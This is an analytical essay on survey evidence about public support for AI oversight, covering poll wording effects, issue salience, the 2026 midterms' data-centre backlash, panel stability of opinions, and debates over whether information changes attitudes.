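Verasight's respondents backed disclosure and independent review by eight to one when asked about each separately, but a different format produced much lower figures in the same month. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,000 adults could tick as many as they liked from a list of seven things they might ask policymakers to do about AI. The most popular, a dividend paid out of taxes on AI companies and data centres, got 39.9 per cent, and 17.7 per cent ticked a strictly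 enforced ban on the use of AI. Neither testing nor independent review was on the list, so the survey does not directly check the 89 per cent figure. Tick lists also produce low figures on any subject, because leaving a box empty takes no effort. But the sceptic's point is roughly that many people who say yes when asked will not make an effort to say so. The sceptic's case is harder to square with the fact that only 8.7 per cent ticked "do nothing".

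### Answers that change with the alternatives

The AI Policy Institute published its June survey to show how firm the majority for oversight is, and all eight wordings of the oversight question did produce a majority. But the survey also contains some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because it tested the same policies against different alternatives.

| Options offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
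| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% to 66% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% to 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% to 47% |
| Data centres with AI guardrails, or with no AI-specific rules | 73% to 6% |

In the survey, 63 per cent of voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to doing nothing, but 21 per cent preferred a ban when standards were also an option. Roughly four voters in ten therefore prefer a ban to doing nothing but not to standards. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure, and an industry lobbyist the second.

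This does not show that voters were guessing, though. The three results on AI regulation are consistent with voters, as a group, ranking standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Similarly, someone who prefers the bus to walking and the train to the bus has a settled opinion about travel. But because of the menu effect, no single pairing can be used to measure demand for the policy that won it.

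The data centre results are harder to defend. The guardrails covered safety requirements, security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. They did not cover water, electricity or noise, the main complaints of people who live near data centres. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described by its organisers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 28 per cent raised environmental damage when explaining their opposition, 15 per cent quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent voiced distrust of AI or its industry. Yet offering these guardrails cut support for the ban by 19 points. The promise of job protection may have won some people over, or the word "guardrails" may have reassured people who didn't ask what they covered.

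The answer options in a poll can mislead the pollster too. The institute writes that 72 per cent of Democrats and 76 per cent of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures appear to come from the last pairing in the table, where the only alternative was a data centre without guardrails and respondents who wanted neither had to choose "not sure". When respondents could reject the data centre, 47 per cent accepted it.

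Wording and sampling can matter as much as the options offered, as two polls from 2023 show. Both asked Americans about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. In January, Monmouth University found 55 per cent in favour and 41 per cent against. On 14 April, Elsey and Moss found 70 per cent in favour, 21 per cent against and 9 per cent who didn't know. The gap is wider among people who gave a view, with 57 per cent in favour in the Monmouth poll and 77 per cent in Elsey and Moss's.

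Some of the difference may be real. GPT-4 and a widely covered open letter calling for a pause in AI research both appeared in March. The samples also differed. Monmouth interviewed 805 people, while Elsey and Moss surveyed an opt-in sample of 2,444 people from the website Prolific, adjusted to match the population. But the gap is the opposite of what we would expect if people's answers about the agency followed from their views about AI. Only 9 per cent of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48 per cent of Elsey and Moss's. Elsey and Moss found that people who expected more good from AI were more likely to oppose an agency, so Monmouth's respondents should have been more supportive of regulation. Instead, their support was 15 points lower.

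Neither poll found anything close to a majority against the agency, and support has not faded since. In 2026 the AI Policy Institute compared formal review of AI to the approval of new drugs, and found 68 per cent in favour of review and 20 per cent in favour of a lighter approach. Elsey and Moss had found almost the same split three years earlier.

### Low on the list

Many people say AI concerns them when a pollster asks, but far fewer seem to worry about it day to day. In the spring of 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Elsey and Moss thought this question was ambiguous, since "concerned" could mean feeling anxious or only thinking that the outcome would be very bad. They instead asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72 per cent answered a little or not at all.

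Two years later, the public still gave AI a low priority, and not only in the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a Seismic Foundation survey from June 2025 of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as less important than problems including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The foundation wants to mobilise the public over AI risk, and the low ranking supports its case for a campaign, so independent confirmation would be useful.

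Gallup, which is not campaigning on AI, asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Its *Most Important Problem* results for March to September 2026 include no category for AI. The nearest, "advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1 per cent. In September, 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership, 13 per cent the cost of living and 10 per cent immigration. Some people worried about losing their jobs to AI may have answered "unemployment", but only 1 per cent gave that answer in September.

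More people rate AI as important when a poll includes it in a list of issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, found that 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. It ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, and the economy ranked first at 84 per cent. AI mattered more to people backing Democratic candidates (54 per cent) than to those backing Republicans (34 per cent). Its rank depends on which issues are listed. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports a September Emerson College poll in which AI regulation came immediately after immigration and petrol prices.

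A September survey by the Associated Press and NORC found that about eight in ten adults considered human control of AI extremely or very important. But in a later AP-NORC poll, reported in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, only about four in ten registered voters said new laws regulating AI should be one of the next Congress's highest priorities, half as many as chose lowering the cost of living.

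People can hold opinions on issues they rarely think about, though sceptics sometimes assume otherwise. Abortion also scored 1 per cent on Gallup's September list, and 46 per cent of Pew's voters called it very important, two points more than AI. Yet hardly anyone thinks Americans make up their views on abortion when a pollster calls. The sceptics have a better argument that support for AI oversight carries little political power. Abortion has organised groups on both sides and voters who will desert a candidate over it, and AI oversight has no comparable bloc. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions settle policy on low-salience issues more than popular demand does. If so, an 80 per cent majority may have less influence than a trade association.

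### What the midterms changed

In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which issues would be among voters' top three in November. Six per cent named AI or data centres, while 93 per cent named inflation and the cost of living.

Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, mattered more in the 2026 midterms than expected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial one. In NBC's exit poll, reported in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 per cent called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33 per cent called them a major factor, and 76 per cent said they would oppose one in their own community. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows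 tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans had included hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. Voters passed 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit construction, including an outright ban in Ohio.

So the claim that nobody votes on AI issues is out of date, but how much the issue moved votes is less certain. In the August survey, 48 per cent of those opposed to data centres planned to vote for the local Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25 per cent for the Republican. The researchers still found a link between opposition and voting intention after allowing for party, ideology and demographic traits. But the survey could not show whether voters opposed data centres before they chose a candidate. Some may have already turned against the Republicans over petrol prices or the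 war with Iran, and then adopted the Democrats' view of data centres.

The result also does little to weaken the sceptical case about oversight institutions. People voted on a specific building, with a site, an electricity bill and a neighbour who had seen the plans, so their votes don't show what they think about testing models before release. The ballot measures resembled the set of options under which a ban gets the most support. Voters could approve a restriction or leave things as they were, and most ballots lacked a third option like the one that cut support for a ban to 38 per cent in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

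Data centres show that an issue can move from the margins to the centre of a campaign within a few months. Pew Research Center found that 61 per cent of voters said they disliked political leaders who supported data centres nearby, while 8 per cent said they liked such leaders. Oversight might follow the same path if an AI accident made it equally concrete. The break-ins by AI agents that developers disclosed in the summer and autumn had not had that effect by November.

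### The Annenberg panel

Converse's test requires asking the same people the same questions more than once, but most AI polls draw a new sample each time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an exception. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed a probability panel of American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Of the 1,320 people in the second survey, 1,241 had also taken the first.

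Over those four months the share saying that government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7, so there may have been no change. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, with a confidence interval for the rise of 7 to 17 points. It rose among both Democrats (57 to 69) and Republicans (39 to 54), and the share strongly opposed went from 31 to 44 per cent.

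The data centre result is evidence against the claim that the public has no views about AI, because people who answer at random don't all move in the same direction. It does support the milder sceptical claim that these views are not very firm, since opinion moved 12 points in four months. Views on regulation might move as fast if a campaign gave people a reason.

The steady figure on regulation could come from either settled opinions or guessing. If the same proportion of people guess "too little" each time, the total stays the same even though different people are giving that answer. Telling the two apart requires surveying the same people more than once, usually to calculate a test–retest correlation. This equals 1 if everyone's position relative to everyone else's is the same in both surveys, and 0 if a person's first answer does not help predict the second. In Converse's simplest model,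 one group never changes its answers, another guesses afresh each time, and both divide in the same proportions. The correlation then equals the share of people in the group that never changes, so a correlation of 0.6 would mean that 60 per cent of people had a real opinion.

Annenberg published four correlations:

| Question | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How often the respondent used AI in the past month | 0.66 |
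| Expected impact of AI on the United States | 0.64 |
| How much the respondent had heard about AI | 0.56 |
| Support for new data centres in the respondent's area | 0.55 |

Converse's model implies that between a third and nearly half of the panel were guessing. That is absurd for the first row, where it would mean that a third of Americans make up how often they use AI. Some had changed their habits (the share using AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent), and others probably couldn't decide whether they had used it "a few times" or "many times". Christopher Achen's *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) argued against Converse that much of the instability comes from vague questions and rough answer scales, and that people's underlying opinions are steadier than their answers. On this evidence, Americans' expectations of AI are about as stable as their reports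 of their own behaviour.

Annenberg published no correlation for the question on regulation, the most important one here, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It gives a confidence interval of −0.3 to +7.1 points for the average change in individual panellists' answers, and the width of that interval depends on how many people switched. After applying the survey's stated allowance for weighting, the width implies that about 27 per cent of the panel moved into or out of "too little". If people's two answers had been unrelated, with the same overall shares, about 44 per cent would have moved. That implies a correlation of about 0.4. The same method gives about 0.5 for opposition to data centres and 0.45 for expecting AI to harm the country, so opinion on regulation appears slightly less stable than opinion on those subjects, though the differences are too small to be sure.

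The assumption least favourable to the majority is that every one of those switchers was guessing and nobody changed their mind. If guessers are equally likely to say "too little" or something else, half of them will switch each time, so 54 per cent of the public must be guessing. They would add 27 points to "too little" and 27 to the other answers. The remaining 46 per cent, who have fixed views, would then divide about 40 to 6 in favour of more regulation. But guessers may lean towards "too little" because it sounds responsible. If they choose it two times in three, like the public as a whole, about 61 per cent are guessing and the fixed views divide roughly 26 to 13. A stronger lean would mean even fewer people have fixed views. A third interview with the same people would help separate guessing from real changes of mind, as it did for Converse, by showing whether answers differ more after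 eight months than after four.

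## The dispute over what information does to opinion

If many supporters of AI oversight are guessing, the obvious remedy is to give them more information. Researchers have argued for forty years about how information affects opinion, mostly on nuclear power, genetics and climate change. Some expect informed people to move toward the experts' view. Others expect them to hold more firmly to the view of their own political side, to discount information from sources they distrust, or to take little notice.

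### The deficit model

The optimistic view grew into a movement after the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *The public understanding of science* (1985). The geneticist Walter Bodmer chaired the group that wrote the report. The Royal Society argued that a public with a better grasp of science would be more prosperous and make better decisions, and warned that hostility or indifference to science was weakening British industry.

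Survey researchers turned this into something they could test. They gave people a true/false quiz ("antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria") and compared the scores with answers to questions such as whether science does more harm than good. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, sum up the expectation behind this work as "the more you know, the more you love it". Critics called it the deficit model, and the name stuck. Spelled out, the argument runs:

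1. Most people know little about the subject.
2. Those who doubt or oppose it do so mainly because of what they don't know.
3. Experts can supply the missing knowledge, and people will take it in.
4. People who have taken it in will judge the subject much as the experts do.
5. So explaining the subject raises support for it.

Hardly anyone disputes that most people know little. The dispute is over whether ignorance causes their doubt and whether informed people will agree with experts. Bodmer's group did not expect such agreement. It expected better decisions, but not necessarily the "right" ones, and wrote that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus". The full argument is therefore partly the critics' reconstruction, though many scientists and officials seem to assume something like it.

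Some AI campaigners do the same. Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, argues that only a mass movement can slow AI development enough to make it safe, and that explaining the risks is the way to build one. He concluded from conversations with friends and family that scepticism "stems from a lack of understanding of what the risks are". His reasoning is the same as in 1985, except that he thinks ignorance makes people too relaxed about a technology rather than too fearful of it.

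Wilson cites Elsey and Moss's survey as support. About 67 per cent of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, yet most worried little about it in daily life. He infers that people haven't understood what superior machine intelligence would imply. That may be right, but people can also understand a danger and seldom think about it, as people who live near a volcano do.

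Wilson also ran a small trial in which 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives, each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned, and 81 per cent said it had made them more favourable to federal regulation. Wilson's claim that this confirms outreach works is too strong, because he had no comparison group and did not ask for people's views beforehand. The figures record what readers thought the text had done to them. The answer scale also offered three degrees of "more" and only one of "less".

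### How closely knowledge and support go together

If ignorance causes doubt, people who know more should be more favourable. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues tested this in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), using 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Within each survey, they estimated how attitudes to science varied with quiz scores among people of the same age, sex and education, and they pooled the resulting 499 estimates.

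The pooled figure was 0.08, meaning that someone whose quiz score is one standard deviation higher (the step from an average scorer to one who beats about five people in six) has an attitude only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. For a yes-or-no question that 70 per cent of people support, that is just under 4 percentage points. A short text would raise support by even that much only if it raised its readers' knowledge by a full standard deviation and the link between knowledge and attitude were entirely causal.

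The figure was 0.14 between general knowledge and general attitudes to science, close to zero between general knowledge and attitudes to genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science. A quiz on biology and genetics predicted attitudes to modified food better, at about 0.07 when the model's coefficients are summed. Allum and colleagues take this to suggest that knowledge matters more when it concerns the thing people are judging. The biology quiz also predicted attitudes to environmental science better than the general quiz did, which doesn't fit the idea perfectly. But if the idea is right, a text about an AI safety institute is more likely to affect support for it than a course in computer science.

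They call the link "shallow but broad", and expect each side to quote the half that supports its view. The link is indeed broad. When they added 200 invented results of exactly zero, to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average fell only to 0.05. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with 149,014 people in 144 countries and got 0.158 for general attitudes, compared with 0.14 in the earlier work. In every country but Morocco, the people who knew most were more favourable than those who knew least. However, their measure of knowledge was crude, with three items, one of which asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine.

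None of this shows that knowledge produces the favourable attitude, and Allum and colleagues deliberately avoid claiming that it does, since people who already like science read more about it. The result is also hard to apply to AI oversight, because knowledge in these surveys is associated with liking science and technology, not their regulators. Teaching people how AI works might even weaken their support for oversight if it made them like AI more, since optimists in Elsey and Moss's survey were more likely to oppose a new agency.

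Bauer and colleagues read the same literature differently. They argue that knowledge makes attitudes firmer without making them more positive, and that it separates people who have an attitude from people who are making one up. In British data, better-informed people's answers to different questions about science were more consistent with one another. This is a fairly encouraging result for AI oversight, because an explanation that turned guesses into opinions would answer a good part of the sceptics' case even if the majority stayed the same size.

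### Knowledge and political identity

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) raised a stronger objection to the deficit model in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of science and their skill with numbers. The model predicts that people with higher scores will worry more, but they worried very slightly less. The correlations with perceived risk were −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy.

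The small averages concealed opposite patterns in two groups. Kahan and colleagues had also measured people's outlook on society. Those who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated the risk of climate change at 7.4 on average, while those who favoured established rank and individual freedom rated it at 3.15. Higher scores on the combined test went with more concern among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and less among the individualists (−0.12). The two groups therefore differed most among people with the highest scores. The same was true for nuclear power.

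Their explanation is that an ordinary person's belief about the climate has no effect on the climate but may have a large effect on that person's friendships. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about warming may lose the goodwill of colleagues, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. People therefore have good reason to believe what their own circle believes, and those who are better at handling evidence are better at finding support for those beliefs.

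The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its fame suggests. The correlations are tiny beside the gap of more than four points between the two outlooks, and a single survey can't show that knowledge caused the division. Kahan and colleagues wanted experiments to check the explanation, and in a later one Kahan and others showed people an easily misread table of figures from a study of gun control. People who were good with numbers read it better only when the right answer suited their politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated this with 2,355 Americans and five political topics, and found that numerate people did better whichever side the right answer favoured. People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics, but skill with numbers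 did not make this bias worse. The 2012 survey's findings still stand, because it measured opinions and not the reading of tables, but their explanation has lost much of its support.

The divide also seems to depend on an existing disagreement between political or religious groups. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analyzed the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. More knowledgeable people were more likely to hold their own group's view on stem cells and human evolution, where the groups were already opposed, but not on genetically modified food, which is controversial for other reasons.

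AI oversight currently looks more like genetically modified food, because the parties mostly agree on concrete duties such as testing before release. A neutral description of an institute does little to trigger Kahan's mechanism, but one that credits President Biden with founding the American institute, or President Trump with renaming it, might trigger it strongly.

### Reading facts through trust

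Another criticism, made by the British sociologist Brian Wynne and summarised by Bauer and colleagues, is that the deficit model worsens the public distrust it is meant to reduce. In his account, scientists who assume that the public is ignorant don't trust it, the public notices and distrusts them in return, and the next survey then seems to confirm that the public is hostile. In 2000 a House of Lords committee criticised the model on similar grounds, and British scientific bodies turned towards two-way dialogue, as the Royal Society recounts in its 2026 return to Bodmer's themes. The Royal Society still hopes to win support this way, and recommends engagement partly because it helps science keep "a public mandate for science spending".

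Drummond told PsyPost (2017) that on every issue in the study, people with more trust in scientists were more likely to accept the scientific consensus, whether they were liberal or conservative, religious or not. Knowledge had no such consistent association with acceptance. This suggests that building trust may change opinion more reliably than providing information, but the finding is also a correlation, and people may trust scientists because they agree with them. Trust also does not explain all differences in opinion. Allum and colleagues cite American research in which people who knew more about genetics were more likely to support biotechnology, even when compared with people who had equal trust in institutions.

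People who know more are sometimes more selective about whom they trust. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants rated scientific claims that somebody disputed. They believed a claim less when the person disputing it was an expert in the field (a difference of 0.32 standard deviations) or had no vested interest (0.21). Only participants with greater scientific literacy made these distinctions. Explaining how an institute works might likewise lead readers to ask who pays for it and whether companies can refuse its tests. Experiments can directly settle whether the named source of an explanation matters when the subject is AI.

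### The case against extinction warnings

Like Wilson, Trippenbach and colleagues want mass pressure for AI regulation, but they think warnings that AI could end humanity are the wrong way to build it. They argue that these warnings fail for three psychological reasons and that explaining them better won't help.

One argument is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, developed in social psychology in the 1980s, people who think about dying feel anxious and cope by clinging harder to their existing worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a warning of human extinction will catch people's attention but then be rejected. However, someone whose worldview already includes suspicion of technology companies could cling to it by demanding regulation instead of rejecting the warning.

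Their own results also weaken the explanation that people avoid thinking about death. In October 2025 they had 1,063 Americans choose the most and least compelling from sets of messages about AI. Messages about jobs ranked first, children second, weapons of mass destruction third and extinction last. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and in focus groups, discussions of children repeatedly returned to teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. People seem willing to think about death when they can picture who dies. The ranking also can't show that any message fails, because one must come last even if all of them persuade.

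The next reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If a quantity doubles every six months, after five years it is 1,024 times its original size, but someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first six months will predict 11 times. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this makes scenarios in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves feel unrealistic. They cite research in which the bias persisted among educated people who knew about it, which would weaken the case for the deficit model, since explaining the error would not correct it.

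Difficulty understanding exponential growth is a good reason to expect people to misjudge how soon a danger will arrive, but a poor explanation of why they would dismiss the danger itself. Two-thirds of Elsey and Moss's respondents already accepted that AI may well surpass human intelligence, without following a growth curve. Many warnings don't rely on exponential growth, including the simplest one, that prominent experts are worried.

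The last explanation is the self-reference effect, psychologists' term for the finding that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues define it that way too, but use it to explain why people don't engage with unfamiliar dangers, which is a different claim and needs its own evidence. Something like it is plausible, since jobs and children are closer to most people's lives than a machine takeover. But inequality is also an everyday experience, and messages about it did worse than messages about weapons few people have ever seen.

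*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film that showed a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the people who survived it, is the awkward case for Trippenbach and colleagues. They list it among the films that mobilised the public, but concede in a footnote that nuclear war might seem both abstract and a threat to human existence. They argue that it wasn't remote in 1983, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

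The reply addresses unfamiliarity but not the avoidance of death. If reminders of mortality make people reject a message, a film in which much of a city burns should have failed even if its subject was familiar. The reply is also weak for Americans, since those under 38 had no memory of the war and no bombing campaign had reached the cities of the American mainland. Most viewers knew nuclear destruction from pictures. If pictures can make a danger familiar enough, a film about AI might do the same. Even if *The Day After* moved opinion less than Trippenbach and colleagues suppose, the example suggests that campaigners should show catastrophe happening to recognisable people rather than stop mentioning it.

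### What a short explainer should do

Suppose participants in an information experiment read a paragraph explaining that an AI safety institute tests advanced models, needs the companies' consent to do so and can't stop a release. The rival accounts lead to different expectations about the paragraph's effect on opinion.

| Account | Support among readers | What else should happen | What would count against it |
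|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit model | Rises, most of all among those who knew least | Readers do better on a factual quiz | Readers learn the facts and support does not move |
| Political identity | Little change on average | The parties move apart if the text contains a partisan cue | The parties move together despite the cue |
| Trust | Depends on who signs the text | Readers who trust the author move more than those who don't | The effect is the same whoever signs |
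| Firmer attitudes | Same ratio of support to opposition | Fewer people are unsure, and answers are steadier weeks later | Answers stay as unstable as before |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Little change, and AI stays low on people's list of concerns | An opening about jobs or children does better than one about extinction | The extinction opening does as well or better |

The percentage in favour can't by itself distinguish the deficit model from the view that knowledge only firms up opinion. If a paragraph of information led everyone who was unsure about the testing bill in the AI Policy Institute's June survey to take a side, and they split in the same proportions as everyone else, support would rise from 71 to 85 per cent. A campaigner could report a 14-point gain even though the ratio of supporters to opponents had not changed. Under the deficit model, that ratio should rise.

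A reader who learns from the paragraph that the institute can't block a dangerous model may think less of the institute but be keener on a law to strengthen it. Both reactions would follow from understanding the facts, so support might fall on a question about the institute and rise on a question about its powers. The deficit model makes a clear prediction only if one already knows which of the two the experts favour, or if the text leaves the weakness out.

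Detecting small effects also requires large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, researchers need about 2,450 people in each half of the sample. For an effect of 0.14, they need about 800 in each. Detecting a difference of 0.08 between Democrats' and Republicans' reactions takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of that size, or nearly 20,000 in total. An experiment with 1,000 participants that finds no effect is therefore compatible with every row of the table.

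## What people know about AI risk and the bodies that oversee it

An explainer's effect depends partly on what its readers already know. Almost everyone in Britain and the United States has heard of AI, but across 47 countries only about one person in six knows of any law or policy that applies to it. No pollster seems to have published how many people have heard of the government institutes that test AI models.

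### Hearing about AI

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 96 per cent of American adults had heard or read at least a little about AI in February 2026, and that 48 per cent had heard a lot, up from 26 per cent in 2022. DSIT (2026), the British government's science and technology department, surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97 per cent were at least aware of AI. Awareness was lower across the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025), where a median of 34 per cent had heard a lot about AI, 47 per cent a little and 14 per cent nothing.

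People mean different things by AI. When Pew asked Americans what technology AI first brought to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. People who favour "AI safety" rules may therefore have quite different dangers in mind, depending on whether they are thinking of ChatGPT or *The Terminator*.

Awareness also drops steeply for some specific uses of AI. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes published in March 2025, 93 per cent of people said they had heard of driverless cars, 90 per cent of facial recognition in policing and 61 per cent of large language models such as ChatGPT. Only 24 per cent had heard of AI that decides who can get a loan, and 18 per cent of AI that assesses welfare claims. Driverless cars are in the news, whereas people who apply for benefits may be unable to tell whether software assessed their claim.

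People were concerned even about little-known uses of AI. NatCen found 59 per cent concerned about AI in welfare assessments, up from 44 per cent two years earlier. If everyone answered both questions, at least 41 per cent of adults were concerned about something they had not heard of before the survey. Their concern may still have been reasonable, since people can sensibly object to a planned road after reading a short description of it. But their answers were based on the description and their general attitudes, and the same is probably true of many answers about oversight institutions.

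All of these surveys named the subject in their questions. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that aims to raise public awareness of the risk of human extinction, instead asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause extinction within a century. It counted anyone who mentioned AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. The share was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in its latest survey.

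Each figure comes from about 300 people recruited through the website Prolific, so even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 24 per cent would be about 5 points. The rise of 9 points since 2024 is probably too large to be chance. The observatory calls its method rough, because some participants did not take the questions seriously and others contradicted themselves. It doubts that the 24 per cent means much by itself, but is more confident that awareness is rising.

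Readers of its write-up raised a better objection, which is that someone may know the argument about AI well and still think nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely. The survey would count that person as unaware. The observatory accepted the point but doubted that it made much difference. It probably makes some, since the question allows only three answers. Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the same number, arguing that if a quarter of the public puts AI in its top three unprompted, the work of raising awareness is nearly done. The observatory thinks a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction is still unlikely. Its question can't settle that, because the 84 per cent of likely voters who agreed with the AI Policy Institute that losing control of AI is a serious risk must include many people who would never have listed it.

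### Confidence and correct answers

Self-rated knowledge of AI is hard to interpret. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half the people in a 47-country study said they did not understand AI or know when and how it is used, yet three in five said they could use it effectively. Both can be true, just as people can drive a car without understanding the gearbox. In DSIT's British survey, 84 per cent of people aged 16 to 19 said they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, against 9 per cent of those aged 85 or over. These answers show who feels comfortable with the technology, but give very little evidence of who could describe how a model is tested.

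For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 how far they agreed with several statements about AI errors, some true and some false.

| Statement | Correct response | Right | Wrong | Neither agreed nor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong | Agree | 74% | 5% | 20% |
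| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question | Agree | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| AI connected to the internet never makes things up | Disagree | 68% | 9% | 24% |
| AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written | Disagree | 51% | 18% | 31% |
| AI makes things up only when someone misuses it | Disagree | 49% | 15% | 36% |

Few people got these wrong, but between a fifth and a third did not commit to an answer. People's tendency to agree with statements probably raises the scores in the first two rows and lowers them in the other three. In a separate item, only 40 per cent said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is "hallucinating", the usual term for making things up, so many people knew that AI does this but did not know the word. Similarly, people might understand that somebody outside the company should check a product but not recognise the name "Center for AI Standards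 and Innovation".

People did worse on questions about how the technology works. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 adults by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research. About 45 per cent thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Chatbots compose text piece by piece from patterns learned in training, although many can now also search the web, which may make the database answer seem reasonable.

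This mistake can affect how people view oversight. Evaluators test models because developers can't tell from the design alone what a model will do. Someone who believes that engineers wrote every answer in advance would see no point in testing for unexpected behaviour, and would think bad behaviour was a decision somebody made. That person could still want strict rules because they distrust the engineers.

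### Laws and institutions

Public recognition of AI companies gives a rough benchmark for how many people might have heard of the American centre. In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, gave 2,187 registered voters a list of companies and asked which they had heard of. Recognition was 96 per cent for Google and Amazon, 74 for OpenAI, 47 for Anthropic and 15 for xAI. It would be surprising if the centre, a small Commerce Department office that sells nothing and had recently been renamed, were better known than xAI.

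Alvarez and colleagues also included a company that does not exist, "Moros", and only 1.8 per cent of respondents claimed to know it. False claims at that rate would have little effect on a high recognition figure but could make up much of a low one. More people would presumably claim to know an invented "AI Safety Board", because it sounds like something that ought to exist.

Pollsters have asked people for their opinions of the centre, but the published results don't show whether respondents had heard of it. In January 2025, for instance, 56 per cent of respondents supported writing the US AI Safety Institute into law, according to Transformer.

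Awareness of the EU's AI Act is better documented, at least in Germany. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli's *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 23 per cent of people there had heard of the EU's rules in June 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The figure comes from telephone interviews with 1,506 people by the polling company Forsa. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports a similar Forsa poll of 1,001 Germans, apparently from late 2024, after the Act had become law. So at most 28 per cent had heard of it, a gain of about five points while the EU debated, passed and publicised the Act. The TÜV Association, which represents inspection and certification businesses, sponsored the later poll and used the result to call for quick implementation, but it had no obvious reason to want the number low. For comparison, about 80 per cent of people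 in nine European countries knew of ChatGPT by the end of 2025, according to CEDMO's *ChatGPT is Widely Known Across Europe*.

People who felt well informed about AI had often not heard of the EU's rules on it. Cremaschi and colleagues estimate that 32 per cent of Germans who rated themselves very well informed about AI knew of the rules, compared with 14 per cent of those who rated themselves very poorly informed.

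*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, asked more broadly whether people were aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, and 83 per cent were not. Awareness ranged from 5 per cent in the Czech Republic, where the AI Act applies, to 49 per cent in China, and Germany was among the advanced economies below 17 per cent. Germany's figure should be higher than Forsa's 28 per cent, because anyone who has heard of the AI Act has heard of a law on AI. The samples differ, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Forsa supplied the Act's name, which can prompt false memories as well as real ones. The share of Germans who could have mentioned the Act unprompted is probably below both figures.

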